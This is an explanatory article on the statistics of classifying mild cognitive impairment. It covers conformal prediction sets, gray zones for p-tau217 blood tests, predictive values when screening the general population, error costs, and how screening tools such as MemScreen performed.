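Moving the borders is still worthwhile when a classifier never predicts MCI, or when missing a case does more harm than a false alarm. *Predicting MCI Status From Multimodal Language Data Using Cascaded Classifiers* shows that this can be done without retraining. The classifier wrongly labelled only one healthy person when the cut-off for an MCI label was a probability of 0.6, and missed only four people with MCI when it was 0.4. Most errors involved people whose probabilities were near the middle.

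### Severity scores and class probabilities

A tool could also return a severity score instead of a class. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues trained their network to predict MMSE scores from the same kinds of input with which it had failed to recognise MCI. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.62 in new ADNI participants and at 0.66 in the Australian AIBL study, where none of their methods had reached an AUC above 0.56 for MCI. The inputs therefore contain a fair amount of information about severity that the MCI label does not capture.

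A correlation of 0.62 leaves about 60% of the variation in MMSE scores unexplained. People with dementia score much lower than everyone else, and that alone can produce a high correlation, even if the predictions rank people near the border of MCI poorly. The predictions also clustered towards the average. In OASIS-3, where most people were healthy, the correlation was only 0.25 to 0.30 for every method.

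A continuous prediction can come with a margin of error. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) puts a band around the predicted course of a person's hippocampal volume. The band is designed to contain the true course with a probability the user chooses. A doctor deciding whether to refer someone must still pick a cut-off, but can see how close the person is to it.

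A classifier can also report a probability for each class, a form of answer between a score and a label. In the severity model with d = 1.5, a person exactly on the lower border has a 47.5% chance of being normal, 47.5% of having MCI and 5% of having dementia, which a single label would hide. The probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of MCI turn out to have it. Calibration can fail in a new population even when the classifier still ranks people as well as before, because the share of people with MCI may differ.

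### Sets of possible classes

Conformal prediction turns probabilities into a set of classes that contains the reference label with a chosen frequency, say 90%. It needs a group of diagnosed people whom the classifier did not train on. With 19 such people, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each person, subtract the probability of their actual class from 1. A high value means that the classifier found the diagnosis surprising.
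2. Sort the 19 values and take the 18th, because 90% of 19 + 1 is 18. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For a new patient, keep every class whose value is no higher than 0.80, which means every class with a probability of at least 20%.

A patient with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% gets the set {CN}, and the patient on the lower border gets {CN, MCI}. If new patients come from the same population as the 19, the sets will contain the reference label at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even for a poor classifier, but its sets will be larger.

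Coverage that holds on average may not hold for MCI. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that no method can guarantee the same coverage for each individual case from limited data without further assumptions. The sets could contain the right label for 97% of cognitively normal people but only 76% of people with MCI, and still reach 90% overall. A developer can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold for each class.

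With separate 90% thresholds and d = 1.5, the severity model gives these sets:

| Severity score | Set |
|---|---|
| Below −0.14 | CN |
| −0.14 to 1.28 | CN or MCI |
| 1.28 to 1.72 | MCI |
| 1.72 to 3.14 | MCI or dementia |
| Above 3.14 | Dementia |

The guarantee holds, but only 17% of people with MCI would get MCI as a single answer, while 44% of cognitively normal (CN) people would get CN alone. Most people with MCI (73%) would get MCI paired with a neighbouring class, and the other 10% would get a set that leaves it out.

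The same pattern appears in spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that radiologists grade as none, mild, moderate or severe. *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging* (2022) applied conformal prediction to these grades and found larger prediction sets and lower coverage for the two middle grades than for the two end grades. Stenosis grading doesn't involve memory clinics or ADNI, so this result is good evidence that MCI is hard to classify partly because it is in the middle of a scale.

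High coverage is easy to achieve if the prediction sets include every label. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) used conformal methods to distinguish Parkinson's disease, atypical forms of parkinsonism and healthy controls. In one version, the sets contained an average of just over two of the three labels, and 22% contained all three. In one analysis, every set included Parkinson's disease, so coverage for that disease was 100%. Readers therefore need to know the average set size as well as the coverage.

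### Withholding the answer near the border

An indeterminate band is simpler than a conformal set. The tool gives no class when a score is close to a border, and the person has further tests. If equal numbers of people have normal cognition and MCI, and d = 1.5, the border is at 0.75 and a tool that always answers misclassifies 23% of them. If the tool withholds an answer for scores within 0.5 of the border, it leaves 30% of people undecided and misclassifies 15% of the rest. Doubling the width of the band leaves 56% undecided and reduces the error rate among the rest to 9%.

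Out of 100 people, the narrower band removes about 12 wrong answers and 17 right ones. The tool then classifies 60 people correctly instead of 77, although its accuracy among those it answers is higher. *SweetDeep* (2025), which screens for diabetes with a wearable device and answers "Don't Know" in borderline cases, likewise states that its own higher accuracy is not a real gain in capability.

Christodoulou, Christofi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based Classification of Mild Cognitive Impairment and Cognitively Normal Patients*, used ADNI data to build a classifier for MCI that can abstain. Its inputs are age, sex, diastolic blood pressure, and amyloid and phosphorylated tau in spinal fluid. Three tree-based models vote, and the tool gives an answer only if their confidence scores are high enough. The best single model correctly classified about 73% of the 592 test records, which corresponds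 to a separation of d = 1.2 in the severity model. The table compares the tool's accuracy with what the severity model predicts for that separation.

| Share withheld | Accuracy among the rest | Severity model, d = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 75% | 74% |
| 25% | 79% | 78% |
| 33% | 80% | 80% |
| 44% | 83% | 82% |
| 58% | 84% | 86% |

The close match suggests that the tool's gain comes entirely from avoiding the overlap. It reaches 83% accuracy only by setting aside 44% of the cases. The paper's abstract gives that share as 23.3%, but its counts, 258 of 592, give 43.6%. The records also represent visits rather than people, and Christodoulou and colleagues describe no step to keep each person's visits together when splitting the data, so even the starting accuracy of 73% may be too high.

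A classifier can improve its accuracy by withholding fewer answers when the groups are easier to tell apart. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues withheld the least certain 14% of answers when separating Alzheimer's dementia from normal cognition, and accuracy rose from 86% to 90%. The withheld answers would have been right only 64% of the time. The method also treats a prediction as less certain when an important type of measurement is missing. This makes sense for patients who have had few tests, but it added less than one percentage point.

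### Blood tests with two cut-offs

Makers of blood tests for Alzheimer's pathology have adopted indeterminate bands more readily than developers of three-class classifiers. Most of these tests measure p-tau217. *Refining Alzheimer's disease biological diagnosis with plasma biomarkers* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to set a low cut-off to miss as few cases as possible and a high one to avoid false alarms. People whose results fall between the two are in a "gray zone" and may need a spinal-fluid test or an amyloid scan.

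*Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care* tested an automated p-tau217 blood test against spinal fluid measurements. With one cut-off, accuracy was 85% in primary care and 89–91% in specialist clinics. With two cut-offs, accuracy rose to 92–94%, but 12–17% of people fell between them. Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, reports that 11–15% of Swedish patients fell in the intermediate zone with a score that combines p-tau217 with an amyloid measure, and 4–8% with the percentage of tau that carries the p-tau217 change.

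These bands are narrow because the test separates its two groups well. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC of 0.93 to 0.96 corresponds to a distance of about 2.1 to 2.5 standard deviations between the group averages. At a distance of 2.3, withholding 15% of answers leaves an error rate of about 8% among the rest, close to what the study found. For normal cognition against MCI, at a distance of 1.5, withholding 15% would leave an error rate of 19%, and the tool would have to withhold 60% of its answers to reach 8%.

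The cut-offs may not suit everyone. *Plasma phosphorylated tau 217 cutoffs* (2026) notes that levels vary with kidney function, body mass index and anaemia, although the primary and secondary care study found no loss of accuracy in people with kidney disease. That study did find lower accuracy, 83%, in people aged 80 or over. *Cut-points and gray zones* (2025) says that clinics have not yet settled how to explain an intermediate result to a patient or what to do next.

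### Predicting amyloid or later dementia instead

The accuracy of blood tests also depends on what they have to predict. P-tau217 identifies Alzheimer's pathology with an AUC above 0.9, and its accuracy did not depend on the patient's cognitive stage. Yet when Xu and Costen gave a classifier p-tau217 and three other blood markers, it separated normal cognition from MCI with an AUC of only 0.69. The studies used different people and tests, so the gap is approximate, but it is too large to be explained by a poor marker. P-tau217 detects a brain change that many people with MCI lack and some people with normal cognition have.

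A tool that predicted amyloid status would therefore be more accurate, and it would help someone considering an anti-amyloid drug. But a family that wants to know why a relative has started missing bill payments would still need a cognitive assessment.

A model can instead be trained to predict later dementia, which is closer to what patients and doctors worry about. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Bondade, 2026) covers 741 ADNI participants with MCI who were followed for up to four years, during which 240 developed dementia. The model used repeated cognitive scores and brain volumes, and reached an AUC of 0.84 when the inputs were chosen without using the test data. Conformal prediction sets with a 90% target contained the actual outcome 90.4% of the time. They gave a definite low-risk answer for 46% of people, a definite high-risk answer for 24%, and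 included both outcomes for the remaining 30%.

The sets were less decisive when the model was trained only on the first phase of ADNI and tested on 411 people from later phases. Coverage was 96.9%, but the sets for 38% of people contained both outcomes, and only 3.6%, about 15 people, got a definite high-risk answer. Around 73 of the 411 developed dementia, so at most about a fifth of them could have received a clear warning. Bondade presents the work as the first of its kind, but *Ensemble learning with Conformal Predictors* (2018) had already applied conformal prediction to the same question. In that study, too, stricter requirements left few patients with a prediction.

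Predicting future dementia brings another form of leakage, because the length of follow-up can partly reveal the outcome. In an early version of Bondade's analysis, follow-up differed between people who developed dementia and those who did not, and the AUC was 0.934. Limiting everyone to four years reduced it to 0.833. Some leakage may remain, because the model uses visits up to the last one before the dementia diagnosis and includes the number of visits as an input. People who develop dementia early have fewer visits before diagnosis, so the count can also partly reveal the outcome. With only two visits per person, the AUC was 0.80.

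Even so, 0.80 compares well with most results for separating MCI from normal cognition without circular features, perhaps partly because later dementia is less ambiguous than an MCI label. But the target excludes everyone who is still normal, and a tool built on it can only be used after someone has diagnosed MCI.

Researchers have begun to extend such forecasts to people without symptoms. Patient Care Online (2026) describes a study that used p-tau217 to estimate the risk of later impairment in older adults with normal cognition. The participants came from research cohorts and trials, so the risks may not apply to primary care patients. Each version of the blood test also still needs its own thresholds. For now, the clearest use is choosing participants for prevention trials, where a wrong forecast affects the trial's efficiency more than a patient's care.

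## What the overlap means for screening in practice

Most of the classifiers described so far were trained on data from research volunteers or memory-clinic patients, many of whom had MCI or dementia. Most older people have neither. When a tool is used to screen the general population, its recall for each class may stay the same, but a smaller share of its MCI labels will be correct, because far more of the people screened are healthy and could be mislabelled.

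### Errors among 1,000 older people

In *Estimating the Prevalence of Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment in the US*, Manly and colleagues (2022) gave a long set of cognitive tests to 3,496 people aged 65 or over from a random sample of a national survey of ageing, and interviewed an informant about each of them. An algorithm based on standard criteria assigned the diagnoses. It classified 22% of older Americans as having MCI (95% confidence interval 20–24%) and 10% as having dementia (9–11%).

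The severity model with d = 1.5, which came close to MEMOIR-VLM's average performance, gives a rough idea of how a three-class tool would classify 1,000 such people. The class borders are set for classes of equal size. The counts are rounded, so some do not add up exactly.

| True class | Labelled CN | Labelled MCI | Labelled dementia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN | 526 | 146 | 8 | 680 |
| MCI | 50 | 120 | 50 | 220 |
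| Dementia | 1 | 21 | 77 | 100 |
| All | 577 | 288 | 136 | 1,000 |
| Share of labels that are correct | 91% | 42% | 57% | 72% |

The tool labels 288 people as having MCI, but only 120 of them do. About half of the 288 are normal. Even the 120 correct labels are not secure, because many people whom community studies classify as having MCI are normal when retested.

MEMOIR-VLM's published confusion matrix gives a similar result. Dividing each cell by its row total shows that the classifier labelled 28.6% of normal people, 55.2% of people with MCI and 12.6% of people with dementia as having MCI. Multiplying these rates by each group's share of this population shows that, out of 1,000 older people, it would label about 328 as having MCI (194 normal, 121 with MCI and 13 with dementia), and 37% of those labels would be correct. In the study's own test set, where about a third of the people had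 MCI, 58% of the MCI labels were correct.

The results are better if the tool only has to detect whether a person has any impairment. In the table, it labels 423 people as having MCI or dementia, and 269 of them (64%) have one or the other. It also detects 84% of the impaired people. Much of the three-class error comes from confusing MCI with dementia, a distinction that a first screening test may not need to make.

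These predictive values depend heavily on how common MCI is, and estimates vary widely. The US Preventive Services Task Force is an expert panel that decides which preventive services to recommend. Its *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020) cites estimates from 3% to 42% for people aged 65 or over, and attributes the range partly to differing diagnostic criteria. If 10% of people have dementia, 7% of the tool's MCI labels would be correct when 3% have MCI, and 65% when 42% do. *Methodological adaptations for applying the Harmonised Cognitive Assessment Protocol diagnostic algorithm* reports a survey in Northern Ireland that used the same protocol as Manly's and classified 15.8% of 1,037 older people as having MCI and 6.2% as having dementia. With those figures, 32% of the tool's MCI labels would be correct.

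Age has an even larger effect on the dementia label. The University of Michigan's *One in 10 older Americans has dementia* reports that 3% of people aged 65 to 69 in Manly's survey had dementia, compared with 35% of those aged 90 and over. If we assume for simplicity that 22% of each group has MCI, a dementia label from the same tool would be correct 28% of the time in the younger group and 83% of the time in the older one. A single published precision figure therefore can't apply to everyone over 65.

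Education affects both MCI prevalence and test scores. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *One in 10 Older Americans Has Dementia* gives MCI rates of 30% for people who did not finish high school and 21% for college graduates. Based on prevalence alone, 52% of the tool's MCI labels should be correct in the less educated group, compared with 40% among college graduates. But if the less educated group scores half a standard deviation worse for reasons unrelated to brain disease, its 52% also falls to 40%.

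A developer could also move the borders to suit the population. With the prevalences from Manly's survey, the borders that maximise accuracy are 1.50 and 2.78, instead of 0.75 and 2.25.

| Out of 1,000 people | Borders for equal classes | Borders for highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 78% |
| MCI recall | 55% | 40% |
| MCI labels that are correct | 42% | 53% |
| Normal people labelled impaired | 154 | 45 |
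| Impaired people labelled normal | 51 | 117 |
| Confusions between MCI and dementia | 71 | 57 |

Accuracy rises by six points because the tool raises far fewer false alarms, but it also classifies half of the people with MCI as normal. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### What each error costs

A normal person labelled as impaired will usually need more tests and may worry for months. USPSTF's 2020 statement notes that some studies found more stress, more depression and a lower quality of life in people who knew they had been diagnosed with cognitive impairment, while others found no association. It describes the evidence on false positives as limited. USPSTF's *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2025), the research plan for updating that statement, adds possible effects on insurance, driving privileges and independence. These harms are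 probably worst for the eight normal people in the first table whom the tool labels as having dementia.

Missing someone with MCI delays the search for treatable causes, such as a medicine's side effects, and planning for later care. In 2020 it was hard to show that this delay mattered, because the four trials USPSTF found of older dementia drugs in people with MCI (1,919 people in all) showed no improvement in overall cognition. Drugs that remove amyloid have since strengthened the case for finding people early. Dumurgier, Paquet and colleagues (2025) point out in *MemScreen* that the average MMSE score at diagnosis in large studies is about 19, while the new drugs are mostly for people who score above 22.

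For many people, a false "normal" result changes little, because nobody would have tested them otherwise. It does more harm to someone who has already noticed a problem and decides not to see a doctor because an app found nothing wrong.

Confusing MCI with dementia mainly affects how much help and freedom a person gets. Someone with MCI who is told they have dementia may give up driving or managing money too soon, while someone with dementia who is told they have MCI may keep driving and managing their own money and medicines for too long. A clinician can often correct this error fairly easily by asking a relative how the person copes at home.

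We can work out what a given border implies about these costs. At a score of 0.75, the lower border for equal classes, a person is equally typical of the normal and MCI groups. But normal people are about three times as common (680 against 220), so someone with that score is about three times as likely to be normal as to have MCI. Labelling them as having MCI makes sense only if missing a case is about three times as harmful as a false alarm. If the ratio of the two harms is k, the best border between normal cognition and MCI is

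d/2 + ln(π0 / (kπ1)) / d,

where π0 and π1 are the shares of normal people and people with MCI. Setting k to 1 gives 1.50, the border for highest accuracy, so a developer who maximises accuracy has assumed that the two errors do equal harm.

The right value of k depends on what happens after a positive result. If the patient just takes a ten-minute repeat test, a false alarm does little harm and k should be high. It should be much lower if the result goes straight into a medical record that an insurer can read. The developer rarely controls what happens after a positive result, which is a good reason to let clinics set the cut-off.

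### Which borders matter for drug treatment

Doctors do not have to distinguish MCI from mild dementia to prescribe lecanemab or donanemab, the two amyloid-removing drugs now in use. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for lecanemab, revised in July 2026, instructs doctors to start treatment in patients at either stage, because the trials enrolled both. Guideline Central's *donanemab-azbt (Kisunla) Drug Information* has the same wording for donanemab. According to Lilly, which makes donanemab, Medicare also covers treatment at both stages if the patient has documented amyloid and the doctor takes part in a registry.

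European approvals also cover both stages. In the European Union, patients must have confirmed amyloid and no more than one copy of APOE ε4 to receive lecanemab, according to its maker, Eisai (2025). EMA's *Kisunla EPAR product information* also restricts donanemab by APOE status.

Most of the 71 confusions between MCI and dementia in the 1,000-person example would therefore make little difference to people considering one of these drugs. The border between mild and moderate dementia would matter more, but a three-class tool puts both in the same class.

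The border between normal cognition and MCI still matters a great deal, because the amyloid testing that the lecanemab label requires before treatment would not catch every false alarm. Going by the spinal-fluid averages in ADNI, a little over a quarter of people with normal cognition have abnormal amyloid. If the same were true of the 154 cognitively normal people the tool labels as impaired, about 40 of them would test positive for amyloid. They would look like candidates for treatment, and only a proper clinical assessment would show that they had no impairment. ADNI's volunteers are not a random sample, so the real number could be quite different.

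Treating these people by mistake could do serious harm. The lecanemab label carries a boxed warning about swelling and bleeding in the brain, which usually cause no symptoms but can be fatal. Patients need an MRI before treatment and again after one, two, three and six months. The risk is higher in people with two copies of APOE ε4, and the label recommends testing for this before treatment.

The normal–MCI border could become less important for treatment if the drugs work before symptoms appear. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) describes TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, a trial that is testing whether early detection and treatment can delay the disease in people without symptoms. A positive result would make treatment decisions depend more on amyloid and less on cognitive class. For now, a clinician must judge that someone has already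 declined before they can be treated.

### Tools tested outside research collections

Few developers design screening tools to distinguish all three classes: normal ageing, MCI and Alzheimer's dementia. Most design them to answer a yes-or-no question, usually whether a person without dementia has MCI. This is considerably easier because the classifier doesn't have to separate MCI from dementia.

MemScreen, a smartphone app that Dumurgier and colleagues built for primary care, is a well-documented example. A patient learns 12 words, answers questions about dates, arithmetic and clock faces, then picks out the words from a longer list. The app combines the score with the time taken, which was usually under five minutes in the general population. The researchers tested it on 2,118 former British civil servants in the long-running Whitehall II study and on 303 patients at five French memory clinics,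 excluding people with dementia from both groups.

They chose the cut-off that worked best in Whitehall II and applied it unchanged in the clinics. The last two rows of the table follow from the published figures.

| | Whitehall II | Memory clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Share with MCI | 14.5% | 46.9% |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity | 78.6% | 93.0% |
| Specificity | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Positive results that are correct | 39% | 64% |
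| Negative results that are correct | 96% | 90% |

The app ranked people equally well in both places, but the cut-off did not transfer to the clinic, where nearly half of the patients without memory-related MCI tested positive. The published formula helps to explain why. It gives a probability of MCI of about 8% for someone with the average score and time of the Whitehall II participants without MCI, which is below the 13% cut-off, but about 22% for the average clinic patient without memory-related MCI. These clinic patients had sought help because of a complaint, and some may have had other kinds of impairment, so they were not a healthy comparison group.

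"MCI" also meant different things in the two groups. In the clinics, it meant a low score on one memory test. In Whitehall II, it meant a combined score at least one standard deviation below average on three tests of reasoning, word-finding and memory. No clinician made a diagnosis, and the cut-off was the same whatever a person's age or education. As a result, age, sex and education alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.73. More than half of the people labelled MCI had left education after lower secondary school or earlier, compared with a third of the others. The clinical criteria for MCI compare people with others of the same age and education, so some of these people may have been labelled MCI only because they had less schooling.

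There is good evidence that MemScreen, a five-minute test, can predict the results of longer tests. It did this better than the MMSE, which had an AUC of 0.79 in Whitehall II and 0.72 in the clinics. There is weaker evidence that it detects what a clinician would call MCI, and none from a sample that includes people with dementia, whom a family doctor would also see.

A tablet test reported in October 2026 did slightly better. *Tablet-based augmented reality test spots mild cognitive impairment in under 15 minutes* (2026) describes a study in which 638 older adults in three countries completed movement, speech and augmented-reality tasks without help. The test's AUC for MCI was 0.90, and it performed comparably in an independent validation.

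If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of equal width, an AUC of 0.90 means that the group averages are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. A balanced cut-off would then give about 82% sensitivity and specificity. In Manly's survey, roughly one in four people without dementia had MCI. At that rate, about 59% of positive results would be correct. This is clearly better than the three-class tool in the first table, partly because the scores separate the groups better and partly because the question is easier. But the study was cross-sectional, so it doesn't show whether the people who tested positive went on to decline.

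Some tools test people repeatedly at home. Stocco (2026) reports on an eight-minute memory exercise that 51 people did online every week for up to a year. Repeated testing should reduce the effect of a single bad day, and practice raised scores by only 0.2% per session. The exercise identified MCI with up to 87% accuracy, but the study compared only 24 patients with memory-related MCI and 27 matched healthy people, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Comparing established patients with carefully chosen controls also leaves out many of the borderline people who are hardest to classify.

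Much larger studies of home testing are under way. *Digital detection of MCI* (Butler, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses smartphone tests from Apple's Intuition study, which enrolled more than 23,000 American adults and followed them for two years. It too classifies people by whether they have MCI, as does a Korean tablet game described in *Scenario-Based Serious Game for Screening Mild Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults*. The Korean study excluded people already diagnosed with dementia.

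Other tools leave out MCI instead. *Web-Based Application for Cognitive and Functional Assessments in Dementia Screening* compared people with normal cognition and people with dementia. The main cognitive test had an AUC of 0.842, while a questionnaire about complex daily tasks had an AUC of 0.906. We would expect this if loss of independence separates dementia from milder impairment. Such a tool would still misclassify a person with MCI as having either normal cognition or dementia.

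PREDICTOM, a European research project, sorts people by risk rather than diagnosis, to help decide who should have expensive tests such as MRI. According to Predictom's *AI-Powered Screening Tool Helps Identify People at Higher Risk of Dementia*, its AI system combines risk factors such as health and lifestyle with a cognitive score adjusted for age, sex and education. By May 2026, the system had assessed 1,180 people at home and identified 189 at higher risk and 202 at lower risk for possible follow-up.

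Testing people from the lower-risk group is a good decision, because a study that follows up only the people a tool flags can count false alarms but not missed cases. The researchers have not yet compared the system with blood or spinal-fluid markers. They report that adding the cognitive score increased the number of people flagged as at elevated risk by 28%. The increase could reflect more true cases or more false alarms, and the biomarker comparison will only partly settle which, since many people with MCI have no Alzheimer's pathology.

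### Whether to screen at all

Even an accurate test justifies screening only if the people it identifies end up better off. In 2020, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) concluded that the evidence was insufficient to weigh the benefits and harms of screening older people who have no symptoms. It stressed that it was not recommending for or against screening. The statement doesn't apply to people who see a doctor about symptoms.

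The review behind the statement covered 59 studies of 49 brief screening tests. These tests were generally more accurate for dementia than for MCI, as the severity model predicts. The MMSE had a pooled sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 90% for dementia. At that accuracy, if 10% of the people screened have dementia, only about half of the positive results are correct.

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) found only one trial that compared screening with no screening, IU-CHOICE, which randomly assigned 4,005 people. After a year, the screened group did not differ from the unscreened group in quality of life, use of health care or planning for future care. Screening also did not increase depression or anxiety. But the trial could easily have missed an effect, because 42% of the quality-of-life data were missing at 12 months and 66% of the people who tested positive refused a diagnostic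 assessment.

That refusal rate may matter more than the choice of classifier. If 66% of the 423 people flagged in the 1,000-person example also refused, about 144 would go on to an assessment. If impaired and healthy people refused equally often, clinicians would identify about 91 of the 320 impaired people. Raising the tool's sensitivity from 84% to 94% would add about 11 more, while halving the refusal rate would add almost 90.

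The 2025 research plan also shows what kind of accuracy study USPSTF will accept for its update. It excludes

- studies that recruit people from memory or neurology clinics;
- case-control studies, which compare established patients with healthy people;
- brain scans, blood tests and spinal-fluid tests used as screening tools;
- questionnaires about daily function and reports from relatives.

Most three-class classifiers fail at least one of these conditions. Excluding studies of clinic patients and case-control studies is sensible, since both can make a test look better or worse than it would in primary care. The last exclusion is more debatable, because a relative's account of daily function is often the best evidence on whether someone has MCI or dementia, and a review without it can't assess how well screening tools separate the two. For its screening questions, the review will combine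 MCI and dementia as "any cognitive impairment", so it largely avoids having to separate them.

The plan does include trials of lecanemab and donanemab, which could change the balance of benefit and harm. USPSTF has not yet issued a new recommendation on cognitive screening. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) reports that the panel met in November 2026 to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025. The drafts on its agenda concerned cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression. Its eventual decision on cognitive screening will have financial consequences, because most US insurers must fully cover any service it grades A or B.

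Some patient groups want Congress to act sooner. A letter published by the National Consumers League (2026) asks members to support a bill that would let Medicare cover blood-based dementia screening once the FDA has approved or cleared the tests. Its supporters argue that coverage could otherwise take many years, and that nearly four in five Americans would want to know if they had Alzheimer's before symptoms disrupted their lives.

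Such tests would not resolve the confusion over MCI. If the 1,000 people had amyloid at roughly the rates seen in ADNI, a perfect amyloid test would be positive in about 180 people with normal cognition and only 110 with MCI. The healthy people who tested positive would learn something about their future risk, but a doctor who read the result as a sign of present impairment would usually be wrong about them.

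### What developers should publish

Developers who propose a screening tool should publish the full confusion matrix as counts of people, because accuracy and AUC are not enough to predict how the tool will perform in another population. With the counts, a clinic can repeat the calculation for MEMOIR-VLM using its own patients' ages and the likely prevalence among them.

The matrix needs margins of error too. In MEMOIR-VLM's test, 90 of 163 people with MCI were classified correctly, so the true recall could plausibly be between 48% and 63%. Its estimated precision in the general population is 37%, but from chance alone it could be roughly 31% to 43%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate among people with normal cognition, since they make up two thirds of the population. A screening study therefore needs a large healthy group as well as enough people with MCI. To measure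 a false-alarm rate of 29% to within two percentage points, it would need about 2,000 people with normal cognition.

Developers should report predictive values for the population the tool is intended for, preferably for several age groups. A company that sells an app to family doctors shouldn't quote the precision it measured in a memory clinic. If it doesn't know how common the condition is locally, it can show how precision changes over a plausible range of prevalences, such as 10% to 30% for MCI.

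The developer should also explain who assigned the reference labels, what information they had, and whether it included any of the tool's inputs. Manly's algorithm, the three tests in Whitehall II and the memory test in the French clinics are all reasonable standards, but they would not pick out the same people. If a second clinician independently assessed a random sample, the results would show how much of the apparent error could be disagreement about the label. The developer should report kappa separately for the border between normal cognition and MCI and the border between MCI and dementia.

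Finally, users need a rule for uncertain cases and an estimate of how many there will be. Suppose the tool in the 1,000-person example only has to separate normal from impaired people, and gives no answer when a score is within 0.5 standard deviations of the border. The number of normal people wrongly flagged falls from 154 to 72, and the number of impaired people missed falls from 51 to about 24. But around 270 people get no answer, and three quarters of them are normal. A clinic that adopts the tool has to decide beforehand who will see these people, which tests they will have and how long they can wait.
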